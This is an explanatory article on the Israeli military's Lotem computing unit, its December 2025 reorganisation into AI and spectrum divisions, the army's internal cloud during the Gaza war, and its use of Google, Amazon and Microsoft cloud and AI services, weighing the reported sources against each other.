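# The Israeli military's Lotem unit and its cloud and AI infrastructure

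## What Lotem was, and what replaced it

Lotem was the main computing and technology unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) from 2003 to 2025. It built and ran the networks, servers and shared software that the rest of the military used, and it wrote the technical standards that let different branches' systems exchange data. A brigadier general commanded it. It belonged to the C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate, the General Staff branch in charge of communications, computing, the radio spectrum and cyber defence (C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence). During the Gaza war of 2023–2025, Lotem ran the army's internal cloud and much of its shared software. In December 2025, the IDF closed the unit and divided its parts between two new divisions of the directorate.

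### Origins, tasks and commanders

The IDF created Lotem and its parent directorate on 3 March 2003 from signals and computing units that had belonged to the Signal Corps and the General Staff's communications branch. Lotem's first commander, Brig. Gen. Yehoo Even Zohav, named the unit after his daughter. The name is also a Hebrew abbreviation, usually translated as Unit for Telecommunications and Information Technology. Azizisearch's *Computer Service Directorate*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry, lists the directorate's four main parts before the reorganisation: the C4I Corps, a brigade for operational communications and electronic warfare, a cyber defence brigade, and Lotem.

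Brig. Gen. Yael Grossman, the unit's last commander, described its work to The Jerusalem Post in April 2024. Lotem stored the IDF's data, ran its fibre-optic cables and supplied mobile phone service, partly through the commercial operator Partner. Grossman called the cables the largest in Israel and Lotem the country's largest mobile phone provider, but gave no figures for either. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the unit summoned reservists digitally, in a call-up that the IDF put at 360,000 people. It also gave the soldiers who were identifying the dead access to dental and other medical records.

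Six brigadier generals followed Even Zohav: Ofir Shoham in 2005, Ayala Hakim in 2010, Daniel Bren in 2013, Rami Malachi in 2016, Omer Dagan in 2019 and then Grossman. Sources disagree about when Grossman took over. TLV Sparks' biographical note, *Brig. Gen. Yael Grossman*, gives July 2022. But journalist Jack Poulson's *Microsoft and Google have been working closely with the Israeli military* cites an interview that Dagan gave as outgoing commander in April 2023, and a conference in July 2023 at which Grossman spoke as commander. Grossman may have been appointed in July 2022 and taken over some months later.

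### Servers, clouds and command systems

A server is a computer that does work for other computers, such as storing their files, running a database or sending them video. An on-premises server is in a building that belongs to the organisation using it, and that organisation's staff buy, power and repair it. If every application has its own servers, some machines sit idle while others are overloaded.

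A cloud pools servers, and software divides the pool into virtual computers. The software gives each application the processing power and storage it needs and takes back whatever it stops using. In a public cloud, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft owns the servers and rents out capacity to many customers. The IDF's internal cloud pools servers in the same way, but the servers belong to the military, so the cloud can grow only as fast as the army buys and installs hardware.

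An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or any other public network. An attacker cannot reach it from outside unless someone carries data or a device across the gap. The network is less convenient to run because staff must bring in every software update and outside data set by a controlled transfer.

Command and control is the military term for how commanders locate their own forces and the enemy, decide what to do and pass on orders. Command-and-control software typically puts positions, reports and video on a shared map and sends orders to units in the field.

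### The units inside Lotem

The army founded Mamram, its central computing unit, in 1959, 44 years before Lotem, and installed its first computer, an American Philco mainframe, in 1961. Mamram runs the IDF's central servers, its closed intranet and the hardware of the internal cloud. Its programming school became a separate unit, Basmach, in 1994. Basmach trains software specialists for the whole military, though people in Israel's technology industry still call them Mamram graduates.

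Matzpen writes command-and-control software for the General Staff. The IDF formed it from two older software units, Leshem and Shoham. According to Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, it now has a second mission, building platforms for data and AI analysis. Matzpen was also formally responsible for logistics and personnel systems, but by 2024 that work belonged to Shachar (also spelled Shahar). Sigma adapted commercial data-analysis products to military use. Ma'of planned and engineered the communications networks, including mobile devices and satellite links, and Hoshen operated the army's communications systems. The IDF has since also named its multi-year development plan Hoshen, which makes recent reports easy to misread.

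The published lists of Lotem's units only partly agree. In spring 2024, shortly before Lotem closed, Poulson and Grossman both named Mamram, Shachar and a computer school (Basmach in Poulson's list). Only Poulson named Sigma and Matzpen, and only Grossman, in the interview, named Ma'of. Matzpen had been in Lotem for years by then. Poulson describes it as a Lotem branch when its commander received an award for a data tool that the army used in the 2014 Gaza war. Hoshen's position in 2024 is less certain, because neither account mentions it.

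### Lotem and the intelligence units

Journalists often confuse Lotem with Unit 8200, the signals-intelligence unit that Poulson compares to a smaller version of the American National Security Agency. Even the Jerusalem Post interview with Grossman called Lotem an intelligence division. Unit 8200 belongs to the Military Intelligence Directorate, a different branch of the General Staff, and was never part of Lotem. The State Comptroller's *Transfer of Military Intelligence and C4I Directorate Units to the Negev* (2021), an audit of the planned move, also treats the two branches as separate bodies.

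Cyber operations are one source of the confusion. *Civilian Disruption, Military Intelligence*, by reserve lieutenant colonel Tzachi Davidi, traces how Unit 8200 turned from a signals-intelligence unit into a cyber unit. The C4I directorate has its own cyber defenders. The IDF once planned to unite the two in a single cyber command. Gross's *Army beefs up cyber-defense unit* reported that the IDF dropped the plan, leaving Military Intelligence with Unit 8200 and intelligence collection, and the C4I directorate with network defence.

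Military Intelligence also has its own technology units. Unit 81 develops equipment for intelligence and special operations, and Sapir maintains the intelligence branch's computer infrastructure. Ofek is an Air Force software unit. Evidence that one of these units bought cloud storage or used AI to select targets is therefore not evidence about Lotem.

Lotem was involved in targeting, though. Grossman told The Jerusalem Post that the unit was very significant for "precision firepower targeting". Lotem also said that before a funeral in Rishon Lezion on 17 October 2023, its analysts had studied Hamas's rocket fire and worked out where launchers aimed at the mourners would probably be, and that parts of this analysis led to Israeli strikes. Lotem differed from Unit 8200 in its place in the military and its main work. Omer Dagan resented the comparison, and complained in 2023 that Lotem was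 a unit "branded less than you're worth".

### The reorganisation of December 2025

Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions* reported Lotem's closure on 2 December 2025 and presented it as a lesson of the war. The directorate, under Maj. Gen. Aviad Dagan (not to be confused with Omer Dagan), now has five divisions. Reports translate their names differently, so the left-hand column of the table gives the clearest form of each.

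| Division | Head in December 2025 | Work | Other English names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bina (AI) | Brig. Gen. B. | Data, AI, cloud and software for the whole military | Information and Artificial Intelligence Division |
| Sphera (spectrum) | Brig. Gen. Racheli Dembinsky | Radio spectrum, electronic warfare, long-range and satellite communications | Spectrum and Communications Division |
| Force Build-Up | Brig. Gen. Yael Grossman | Strategy, policy, partnerships with industry and foreign militaries | Manpower Building Division |
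| Operations | Brig. Gen. Omer Cohen | Operations; includes the C4I Corps | Operational Division |
| Cyber Defense | Brig. Gen. L. | Protection of military systems and Israel's cyberspace | Cyberspace Defense Division |

Bina, Hebrew for "intelligence" in the sense of understanding, took over Mamram, Matzpen, Shachar, Basmach and an AI Center of Excellence, according to Ynetnews' *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'*. Sphera received Ma'of, Hoshen, a unit called Prisma and the Spectrum Warfare Center. Neither Ynetnews nor Globes mentions Sigma. The split largely undid the 2003 merger by placing the computing and software units in Bina and the communications units in Sphera.

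The directorate calls the new arrangement a "capsule" model. CTech's *IDF unveils new AI command as Israel prepares for the next decade* explains that each division handles everything in its field, from development to operation, without waiting for a central body. Globes reports that the AI work was brought together because training language models on military data is safer for the data when done in one place, and because the training is expensive. By then the army had three times as many graphics processors, the chips that do this work, as on the eve of the October 2023 attack. Globes also reports that specialists in a new post, "AI scientist", will sit with divisions and brigades and analyse data for their commanders.

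The reports differ on some details. Ynetnews counts three of the five divisions as new, while Emanuel Fabian's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate*, in The Times of Israel, counts only Bina and Sphera. Fabian calls Grossman's division "force build-up", which fits better than the "Manpower Building" used by Ynetnews and CTech, because the division plans future capabilities and does not recruit soldiers. He dates the Cyber Defense Division to 2018, but *Artificial Intelligence Has Begun to Change the Rules of the Game in Cyber* (Hatoni, 2026) covers a September 2026 conference marking the division's tenth anniversary.

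The evidence about the two senior women, Grossman and Dembinsky, is better than it first looks. Ynetnews and CTech report that Grossman moved from Lotem to Force Build-Up and Dembinsky from Mamram to Sphera. CTech drew partly on Ynet, so the two are hardly independent sources, but Fabian separately confirms Grossman's post. Globes agrees that Dembinsky heads the spectrum division, but it gives her a different previous job and says Grossman heads the "ICT and Cyber Defense Division". That title looks like a garbled name for the whole directorate, which Aviad Dagan commands.

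Accounts of Sphera's best-known achievement also differ. Military officials told Fabian that the 5114th Spectrum Battalion, an electronic warfare unit, brought down about 25% of the 1,100 drones that Iran launched in June 2025. Ynetnews credits the Spectrum Warfare Center with downing about 25% of all drones launched at Israel over two years. One account is probably a distorted copy of the other, and the first is easier to trust because it states the total number of drones.

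The new AI division also contains an all-reservist unit called AIDF. During the war, senior officers had noticed that reservists from technology companies could solve problems that regular soldiers had spent months on. Lt. Col. N., who led the creation of AIDF, told the Israeli news site Walla that the unit was still recruiting and would have about 100 posts in its first phase. The Jerusalem Post carried the interview. AIDF's task is to start AI projects across the military, especially in places without their own software unit. N. also described two of the division's early projects. "Osnat" builds scenarios for headquarters exercises, and the other is a tool for finding suppliers and checking price estimates before the army buys.

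These changes concern the directorate's central bodies, where about half of its personnel serve. The other half work as signals and computing staff throughout the military, down to battalion level. At the time of the reorganisation, thousands of the directorate's soldiers were moving to a new campus in Beersheba, which was to house its headquarters.

### Alumot and the new AI branch

The IDF has also presented a unit called Alumot, which brings combat soldiers together with programmers, information researchers and AI specialists. Aviad Dagan said it would make the army's data and AI capabilities available to troops at the front. He called it a unit, and the work described in The Jerusalem Post is data and AI, although the Post introduced Alumot as a "cyber defense division". Dagan's role in the announcement suggests that Alumot belongs to the C4I directorate, but the Post does not place it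 in Bina or any other division.

The IDF is making a larger change outside the directorate. In June 2026 the chief of staff, Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir, said that the IDF would set up a robotics and drone corps, according to Walla's *Chief of Staff: IDF Will Establish a Robotics and Drone Corps* (2026). By September the plan had become a branch for unmanned systems and artificial intelligence. NEWSru.co.il's *IDF Creates Artificial Intelligence and Robot Forces* (2026) reported that Zamir had signed the order creating the branch and that a launch ceremony was planned for Hanukkah in December. According to Swan's *Robotics wars* (2026), the branch will develop and deploy robotic systems on land, at sea and in the air, some for missions without soldiers alongside. It is separate from the AI and autonomy administration that the Defense Ministry opened in January 2025.

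The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* wrote on 2 November that the IDF "has set up" the branch. That was premature, or at best true on paper, because on 2 December Sky News Arabia's *Israeli Army Prepares to Establish a Military Command for the Space Branch* still described efforts to establish it. The Yeshiva World lists the branch beside the AI and spectrum divisions of the C4I directorate, not above them, and no report describes a former Lotem unit moving into it. Ma'of, for example, was still part of the directorate on 7 December 2026, when Abramovich's (2026) *The IDF Is Using AI in Operations* quoted its commander. It is not yet clear how the branch and Bina will share the work on AI.

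### Where the information comes from

Public knowledge of Lotem and its successors comes from officers' public statements, documents and anonymous insiders. Officers know the systems at first hand, and their statements are good evidence that a unit or programme exists and of what the army wants from it. However, they choose what to disclose, and outsiders can rarely check their performance figures. Documents include leaked commercial records, state audits, and the conference programmes and LinkedIn posts that Poulson used. They can establish dates, customers and purchases, but an invoice for cloud storage does not show what the buyer stored. Anonymous insiders can describe how soldiers used a tool in practice, including uses that neither the army nor a supplier would advertise. Readers cannot judge these insiders' positions or motives, so their accounts deserve more weight when several agree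 or a document supports them.

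## The army's internal cloud and networks in the Gaza war

### The operational cloud

The operational cloud is the IDF's internal cloud, which Mamram runs on military servers. During the Gaza war, it hosted applications for marking targets, a portal for watching live drone video, and systems for command and fire control. Col. Racheli Dembinsky, then Mamram's commander, gave the best description of it on 10 July 2024 at "IT for IDF", a conference in Rishon Lezion. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained a recording and used it in an investigation, which Responsible Statecraft also published as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

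Dembinsky called the cloud a "weapons platform". It hosted programs for marking targets, watching them and passing orders to whoever would fire, all of which a headquarters has to do when planning a strike.

*IDF Signal Corps* (Rosenne, 2026), an unofficial history of the corps in the war, quotes a Mamram lieutenant whose team looked after the cloud's network connections. In May 2025, a few hours before Israeli aircraft took off to bomb Yemen, the team found a communications fault in some of the aircraft's systems that could have made their video less accurate. The air force, the navy and Military Intelligence all needed the same information, some of it through the shared map MapIt and the video site Z-Tube. The team checked the data routes one by one and fixed the fault 45 minutes before the operation's planned start. A month later, during Rising Lion, Israel's campaign against Iran, a fault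 affected several military systems that relied on Mamram's storage, and repairs took two days. The lieutenant's account first appeared on the C4I directorate's own website, so a favourable ending is to be expected, but the army had little reason to invent a storage fault during a campaign.

Mamram had been building clouds for some time before the war. Col. Y., its commander in March 2022, said in JNS's *IDF colonel* that it processed data both in central data centres and at the "edge", close to units in the field. Mamram had also begun to use commercial companies' cloud systems alongside its own. The American software company Red Hat supplied part of the edge system, which consists of small local extensions of the central cloud that Mamram calls "cloudlets". According to Red Hat's marketing page *Edge computing flexibility enables critical defense and security advantages*, setting up computing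 services for a field unit used to take weeks and now took three to six hours.

### Joining the services' networks

The IDF's services need to share data for a shared cloud to be useful, but for years they kept it to themselves. Col. Eli Birenbaum, who worked on the army's digital standards, explained in Defense News' *Israel pushes military digital transformation in the age of 'artificial intelligence war'* that the air force, navy and ground forces each had their own data networks. The 2006 Lebanon war exposed the problem, because intelligence and air force units were using data well but could not connect to the troops on the ground.

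By the 2014 Gaza war, ground units had a command-and-control system called Tzayad. Saar Tzur, who commanded an armoured brigade in that war, told an Israeli newspaper quoted by Rosenne that the system made it faster to point out targets. In open country, a platoon commander could identify a target by radio as the tank beside the tree. In Gaza, a commander might face a thousand windows or more, and directing the other crews to the right one took five to ten minutes. With Tzayad, the commander touched the window on a screen with a pen, and a target number appeared for everyone.

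Each command-and-control unit kept its own map database until Military Intelligence set up a central one for the whole army. In 2019, the chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, created a digital transformation division to give the services common infrastructure. Birenbaum's job there was to make sure new systems followed common standards and could run in a cloud.

### What failed on 7 October

About four and a half months into the war, Calcalist asked Grossman why technology that the army had boasted about for decades failed on the morning of the Hamas attack (*Everyone who deals with security today looks at the field*, 2024). She answered that technology will always need good people, fighters and commanders to operate it, and that an army cannot "speak only in bits" to an enemy who does not use them. She added that the surprise was smaller in places the army "knew and dealt with", but did not name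 any.

According to Rosenne, the attackers damaged most of the unmanned communications sites along the Gaza Division's front line and overran the Re'im camp, which held the headquarters of the division and its two regional brigades. Rosenne calls putting all three headquarters in one poorly defended camp a serious mistake. Brig. Gen. Yossi Karadi, then the chief signal officer, said that the radio system rerouted traffic to the sites still standing. But Col. Uri Levin, who drove south with a handful of soldiers on the morning of the attack, wrote that command and control had collapsed and that he and others ran the battles from their private mobile phones. He directed aircraft by phone and used WhatsApp to send a battle plan drawn on a screenshot of Google Maps.

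Grossman told The Jerusalem Post that Lotem had kept virtually all its services running nationally that day, because no critical asset existed in only one place. This account and Levin's can both be true, since a second copy of a database in another city keeps the data available but does not help a battalion whose nearest mast is down. Grossman also said that the attack had shown where the army needed more backups.

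### The network inside Gaza

The ground forces that entered Gaza from 27 October 2023 simultaneously used voice and data radios, point-to-point links, a military mobile network, the civilian network and satellites. Commanders carried encrypted smartphones, messaged each other on an operational chat much like WhatsApp and uploaded files to a shared drive, according to defence sources in Responsible Statecraft. The phones also delivered rocket warnings to troops inside Gaza, which Grossman told Calcalist the army had never done before. An application called Pillar of Fire, added two months before the attack, showed commanders where their forces were and let them measure distances and draw routes.

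Getting a signal in Gaza was difficult. Signal soldiers carried antennas and relays onto rooftops, sometimes under fire, and took them down again when the force moved on. Karadi called the areas of coverage "bubbles" of communication. A soldier inside one could watch drone video but would lose the connection a few metres outside it. Batteries had to be supplied and recharged, and so many units were working close together that their radios interfered with each other. By the end of 2023, the army had put up tall masts inside Gaza to improve coverage.

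Tunnels were a further problem, because radio waves travel poorly through earth and concrete. Grossman told The Jerusalem Post that her staff had done a great deal to make communications reliable underground, in places such as Khan Yunis. She said they had also built new data infrastructure for tunnel operations, but she did not explain how the communications or the infrastructure worked.

Tzayad had never run on such a scale. One night before the invasion, the chief of staff called an urgent meeting about whether it was ready, and Karadi told him to go ahead. According to Rosenne, it held up, but traffic was so heavy that engineers had to repair and improve it during the fighting. Ular, a map system on adapted civilian smartphones, replaced paper maps. Hamas captured some of these devices and broke into them, so the army kept Ular disconnected from Tzayad.

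The 2023 invasion of Gaza can be described as the first in which the army's whole ground force depended on these systems. Dembinsky called the war "the first digital war", but Nati Cohen, a former chief communications officer, had already given that title to the 2014 war. According to The Jerusalem Post (2024), Grossman said in early 2024 that she and other officers could manage the war from secure phones and the army's own clouds. She also said her staff had built extra clouds, or "cloud factories", for the new data.

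### The overload of October 2023

The number of users rose faster than the army could add servers. Grossman told The Jerusalem Post that the military's personnel and computing needs tripled after 7 October. All Israel News' *IDF has fended off more than three billion cyberattacks since Oct 7* quotes Dembinsky as saying that called-up reservists caused several peaks in use, one of them "reasonable", followed by an "extraordinary amount of users" on 27 October, the eve of the ground invasion.

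By that point, Mamram was allocating computing resources at 120% of capacity. Dembinsky did not explain the figure, but cloud operators can allocate more capacity than they have because most applications use only part of their share at any moment. When all the applications are busy at once, they have to wait for processors and slow down. Dembinsky said that the overloads and slowdowns would have overwhelmed the unit if it had done nothing.

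Mamram first regulated how much computing and storage its systems could use and activated all the spare servers in the army's warehouses. When this was not enough, it set up another data centre for operational systems. That was also insufficient, so the army decided to "go outside, to the civilian world" and buy capacity from commercial cloud companies.

All Israel News ends its quotation at the new data centre, which makes the problem sound solved. The +972 recording is the source for the decision to buy outside capacity. Oded Yaron reported the same thing in Haaretz. According to a summary of his article, *IDF Computer Systems Targeted by Billions of Cyberattacks during War* (Yaron, 2024), Mamram was relying more on civilian clouds through Project Nimbus, the government's contract with Google and Amazon.

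It is less clear how much the purchases reduced the load on the operational cloud. Dembinsky did not say which services the army bought, and the IDF told +972 and Local Call that classified information and attack systems on the internal cloud had not moved to public clouds. If so, commercial capacity could help only indirectly, by taking other work off the army's servers or by supplying services the army lacked. Dembinsky said that the companies' most important advantage was their AI, not their storage.

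A security source told +972 and Local Call that a different system, an intelligence system that served as the basis for many attacks in Gaza, did crash: "There were 30 times more users, so it just crashed." The source did not say that this system ran on Mamram's cloud, and Dembinsky spoke of slowdowns, not a crash, so the figure of 30 is not evidence of the load on the operational cloud. The source said only that the army considered moving the system to a public cloud, but Data Center Dynamics reported the move as a fact in its summary.

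Nobody in these reports blames the overload on hackers. In the same speech, Dembinsky said the IDF had blocked three billion cyberattacks since the war began, including some aimed at the operational cloud. Dark Reading's *IDF has rebuffed 3 billion cyberattacks since Oct. 7, colonel claims* noted that she gave no details of the attacks. A total that large probably includes the automated probes that every big network constantly receives, so it is a poor measure of how serious the attacks were.

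### Why rented capacity copes with a surge

Suppose an army owns its servers rather than renting them. It has 100, each able to support 100 users, and on an ordinary day its 8,000 users need only 80 of them. When war breaks out, the number of users triples to 24,000, so the army needs 240 servers. It finds 30 in a warehouse, bringing its total to 130, enough for 13,000 users. If it lets everyone on, each user gets a little over half the computing power they need. Buying another 110 servers means ordering them, finding a building and installing power and cooling, which can take months.

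The army could have bought all 240 before the war, but 160 of them would have stood idle in peacetime. With a commercial cloud, it can rent the missing 110 within hours and give them back after the war. As the security source in Responsible Statecraft put it, "You pay a million dollars, and you have a thousand more servers." The provider can keep enough servers in reserve because it has thousands of customers, who rarely all have an emergency in the same week.

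Renting cloud capacity from a company works only for data that the army is willing to let out of its own buildings, and only while the connection holds and the company is willing to sell.

### The AI supercomputer

The IDF has also continued to buy its own large computers. Israel Hayom reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, had won a tender worth tens of millions of shekels to build the army a supercomputer. The army wants to use it to analyse very large amounts of data and draw conclusions from them with AI. Such a machine has tens of thousands of processors working in parallel. The project is one of two to build supercomputers for the defence establishment.

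The dispute was over which subcontractor would set up and run the site. HPE supplies the processors and storage, and the tender let it choose the subcontractor in cooperation with the IDF. It picked a private Israeli company over Rafael, the state-owned arms manufacturer. Unnamed defence industry sources objected that a private company could not match Rafael's security, and that a foreign buyer might acquire the company and the secrets it held. They also pointed out that Iran had aimed most of its missiles and drones at strategic sites of this kind. The ministry could not change the terms, because the parties had signed them before October 2023. According to one source, the IDF itself did not want Rafael, which it considered too bureaucratic.

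The Defense Ministry replied that technology and cyber experts accompany all its projects for security purposes, but did not address the choice of company or the risk of a foreign sale. The critics' argument about ownership is reasonable, though Israel Hayom does not say whether any of its sources had ties to Rafael, which had just lost the contract.

Israel Hayom does not name Lotem or Mamram, so the supercomputer cannot be counted among Lotem's systems, and it is unclear whether it is running yet. It is separate from the national supercomputer that the company Nebius provides for universities and industry. The national supercomputer opened for applications in January 2026, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open, Offering Discounted Nvidia B200 GPUs Accelerators* (2026).

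Mamram's commander, Col. Gilad Yavin, said in December 2025 that the unit would build its own "AI factory", a computing centre for creating AI models, with tens of thousands of graphics processors. Rosenne quotes Yavin as saying that it would use the infrastructure of "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out such processors, so that the army could expand its computing power as needed. Yavin did not mention the HPE machine.

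## Project Nimbus and the commercial clouds

When Mamram ran short of servers in October 2023, Israel's defence establishment could already buy from commercial cloud companies in several ways. The army's Microsoft Azure purchases and the planned Sirius cloud are separate from Project Nimbus, though news reports often use that name for all of these arrangements. Military Intelligence's storage on Amazon Web Services (AWS) may fall under Nimbus, but Lotem belongs to a different branch.

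| Arrangement | Buyer | Purpose | Classification | Link to Lotem's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Nimbus (Google, Amazon) | Ministries, public bodies, the defence establishment | General computing, storage and AI | At first reportedly unclassified only; now disputed | Mamram relied on it more during the war |
| Azure contracts (Microsoft) | Defense Ministry and dozens of army units | Storage, AI services, engineering support | Partly for air-gapped systems; Unit 8200 planned to store secret and top secret data | Matzpen was a customer |
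| Intelligence storage on AWS | Military Intelligence Directorate | Surveillance data from Gaza | Intelligence material of uncertain classification | None known |
| Project Sirius (planned) | IDF and Defense Ministry | Core operational systems | Classified | No unit named, though Mamram hosts systems of this kind |

### The terms of Nimbus

Google and Amazon won the $1.2 billion Nimbus tender in 2021, and Microsoft was among the losing bidders. The contract runs for an initial seven years, according to Transcend Media Service's *‘No Restrictions’ and a Secret ‘Wink’*, a reprint of an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* describes the 63-page tender document that sets the rules for buyers. Bodies on the government's list that want cloud services must buy them from Google or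 Amazon unless two government committees grant an exemption. The Defense Ministry kept buying from Microsoft, so it may have had an exemption.

The list includes two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries. Amazon sold software to both companies in 2024 and 2025, as The Intercept (2025) learned from Amazon's financial data and emails. Nimbus customers can also get other companies' programs through online marketplaces, and Google's marketplace includes Foundry, a data-analysis tool made by the American defence contractor Palantir. In return for the contract, Amazon agreed to spend 20% of the contract's value with Israeli suppliers, according to Amazon Web Services' *AWS fact sheet Israel* (2026).

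Google opened data centres in Israel in 2022 and Amazon in 2023. These let even the more sensitive security bodies store data without fearing foreign courts, according to Anatoly Kushnir, co-founder of Comm-IT, an Israeli company that helps military units move to the cloud. He spoke to +972 and Local Call for an investigation that Responsible Statecraft republished. The legal protection is incomplete, though. The Jerusalem Post reported in late October 2025 that Nimbus data stays in Israel but most of the AI processing still happens abroad.

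### What the companies may refuse or disclose

The contract bars Google and Amazon from cutting Israel off, even if its use of their products breaks their terms of service, according to leaked Finance Ministry documents. A company that tried to do so would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties, according to *No Restrictions and a Secret Wink*, The Wire's reprint of the investigation. Dawn reported that an Israeli official told The Guardian there could be "no restrictions" on what Israel moves to the two clouds, including military and intelligence data. If that is right, the early reports that the army would upload only unclassified material described a policy the army could change, not a limit in the contract.

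A foreign court can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. The Nimbus contract reportedly gets around such a ban by having the company pay the Finance Ministry a sum based on the telephone code of the country that demanded the data. A payment of 1,000 shekels means the United States (code 1), 3,900 means Italy (39) and 3,530 means Ireland (353). A company that cannot lawfully identify the country even in this way pays 100,000 shekels within 24 hours.

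The Guardian presented a legal opinion that described the code as a way around American and European law. The Finance Ministry called the claim that its suppliers break the law "false, irresponsible, and baseless", but said that the agreements were confidential and that it would not discuss their terms. In the reply printed by The Jerusalem Post, the ministry did not specifically deny that the payments exist.

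### Google's account and the draft contract

In April 2024, a Google spokesperson told TIME that Nimbus was for ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education". The spokesperson said the work was not aimed at secret or highly sensitive military computing related to weapons or intelligence.

Days later, TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* revealed a draft contract dated 27 March 2024. The Defense Ministry already had a "landing zone" in Google Cloud, an area with its security rules, user permissions and network connections set up so that new applications could be added without starting from scratch. The ministry wanted to open the zone to "multiple units" and automate parts of the process. Under the draft, Google would advise it for a year from mid-April, for just over $1 million after a 15% Nimbus discount. The copy TIME saw was unsigned,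 and a Google employee wrote in a comment on it that the parties would sign "offline as it's an Israel/Nimbus deal".

The draft shows that Google's list of civilian ministries left out an important customer. It does not show that the ministry put classified work on Google Cloud, and TIME found no evidence that the service was used for targeting. The draft does not name the units that were to join, so it cannot be tied to Lotem. Google's wording also does not rule out ordinary military work, such as personnel records. But Google employees told TIME that the company has little ability to see how governments use its cloud, so Google's statement is better evidence of what it meant to sell than of how the army used it.

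### The Azure records

For years the army's main commercial cloud was Azure, according to military and industry sources cited in Responsible Statecraft. The best evidence about its use of Azure is a set of leaked records from the Defense Ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, reported in +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. Dozens of units bought Azure services, including Matzpen, which was then part of Lotem. Others, such as the Air Force's Ofek and Military Intelligence's Sapir and Unit 81, were outside Lotem. The article does not itemize Matzpen's purchases or explain what it used them for.

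Between October 2023 and June 2024, the ministry paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support. That is about $526 an hour, and roughly equivalent to a dozen engineers working full-time for nine months. This is not a large workforce for a whole army, but Microsoft's engineers could become closely involved with particular units, as an intelligence officer said of those who worked with Unit 8200.

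Translation made up about half of the army's average monthly use of Azure's AI services in the first year of the war. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, made up about a quarter. The army also used tools for turning speech into text and for analysing documents. It started buying GPT-4 through Microsoft in August 2023. OpenAI's terms banned military use until January 2024. OpenAI said only that it had no partnership with the IDF, which does not rule out the army's access through Microsoft.

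+972 Magazine reported that the army's use of Azure's AI services in March 2024 was 64 times higher than in the month before the war. The Associated Press, drawing on internal company information, reported in February 2025 that use in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than in the week before the Hamas attack. If both figures measure the same services, use in that week was only about a third of the average for the month before the war. Much of the week fell in the Jewish festival of Sukkot, when many Israelis are on holiday, which may partly explain the difference. The 64-fold figure has the steadier baseline, but both start from a time when the army was barely using these tools. The army already used storage heavily, and that use grew much less. Average monthly storage use in the first six months of the war was 60% higher than in the previous four months.

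About a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, which have no outside connection. Microsoft packages some of its AI tools for such systems as "disconnected containers". A container bundles a program with everything it needs to run, so staff can carry it into the isolated network and run it on the army's own servers. Itai Binyamin, then an AI expert working with Azure, explained the method to a group of Mamram graduates in 2022 and demonstrated Microsoft's facial recognition on a news video. His talk shows how the army could use commercial AI on classified data without sending the data to a company, so a Microsoft invoice does not prove that secrets left the army's network. The talk is not evidence that Mamram bought the tools.

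### Whether classified material left military networks

The IDF denied that classified information had left its networks, but three intelligence sources told +972 and Local Call that Military Intelligence kept one of its data systems on AWS. The system held surveillance material on almost everyone in Gaza, including some of the billions of audio files that the army had no room for. One user described working with two screens, one connected to the army's private systems and the other to AWS.

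The sources said the army had used this system for mass surveillance since at least the end of 2022. Amazon's Israeli data centres opened only in 2023, so either the data was stored abroad at first or the system moved to AWS later. Military Intelligence still kept most of its information about militants on its own computers, and defence sources called the operational value of the AWS material "negligible" by comparison. But three people who took part in attacks said the AWS material had supplied "supplementary information" before some airstrikes. In another case, an officer used it to find out who was in a crowded building where a senior Hamas member was hiding, and the army called off the attack.

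Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as "operational" or secret. Kushnir told +972 and Local Call, whose investigation Responsible Statecraft republished, that the most secret material and "the operational side" were not on the civilian cloud, but that some intelligence was. He seems to have used "operational" to mean the systems that direct troops and fire, such as those on Mamram's cloud. Someone planning a strike might reasonably call a recorded phone call operational too, once it helps to choose the target. The army may also give a low classification, or none, to recordings of people it does not suspect of anything.

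That explanation fits Unit 8200's use of Azure less well. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. The leaked documents do not show how much of the secret material it moved. They suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of that data may have belonged to other units.

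After the article appeared, the IDF denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to accept. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* reports that Microsoft's own inquiry found evidence that the Defense Ministry had used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. However, the inquiry did not examine the contents of the storage, so it could not determine how the army had classified them.

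Another leak concerns Amazon. In early 2024, an IDF department called Rolling Stone reportedly uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an AWS data centre near Tel Aviv. It wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, for facial recognition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, a November 2026 summary of The Guardian's investigation. In the Azure records, Rolling Stone is the name of the system for managing the Palestinian population registry, so the army seems to have used both companies for this work. This time, the IDF said only that it does not comment on contracts or services related to operational needs. AWS said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud.

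Intelligence data therefore very likely left military networks, and some of it was probably formally classified. The evidence concerns Military Intelligence and the population registry, and does not show that Lotem moved the operational cloud's targeting and fire-control applications to a commercial provider.

### Microsoft's withdrawal from Unit 8200

The Unit 8200 project began with a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both sides then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. Microsoft says the purpose was cybersecurity and that it did not know of any surveillance of civilians.

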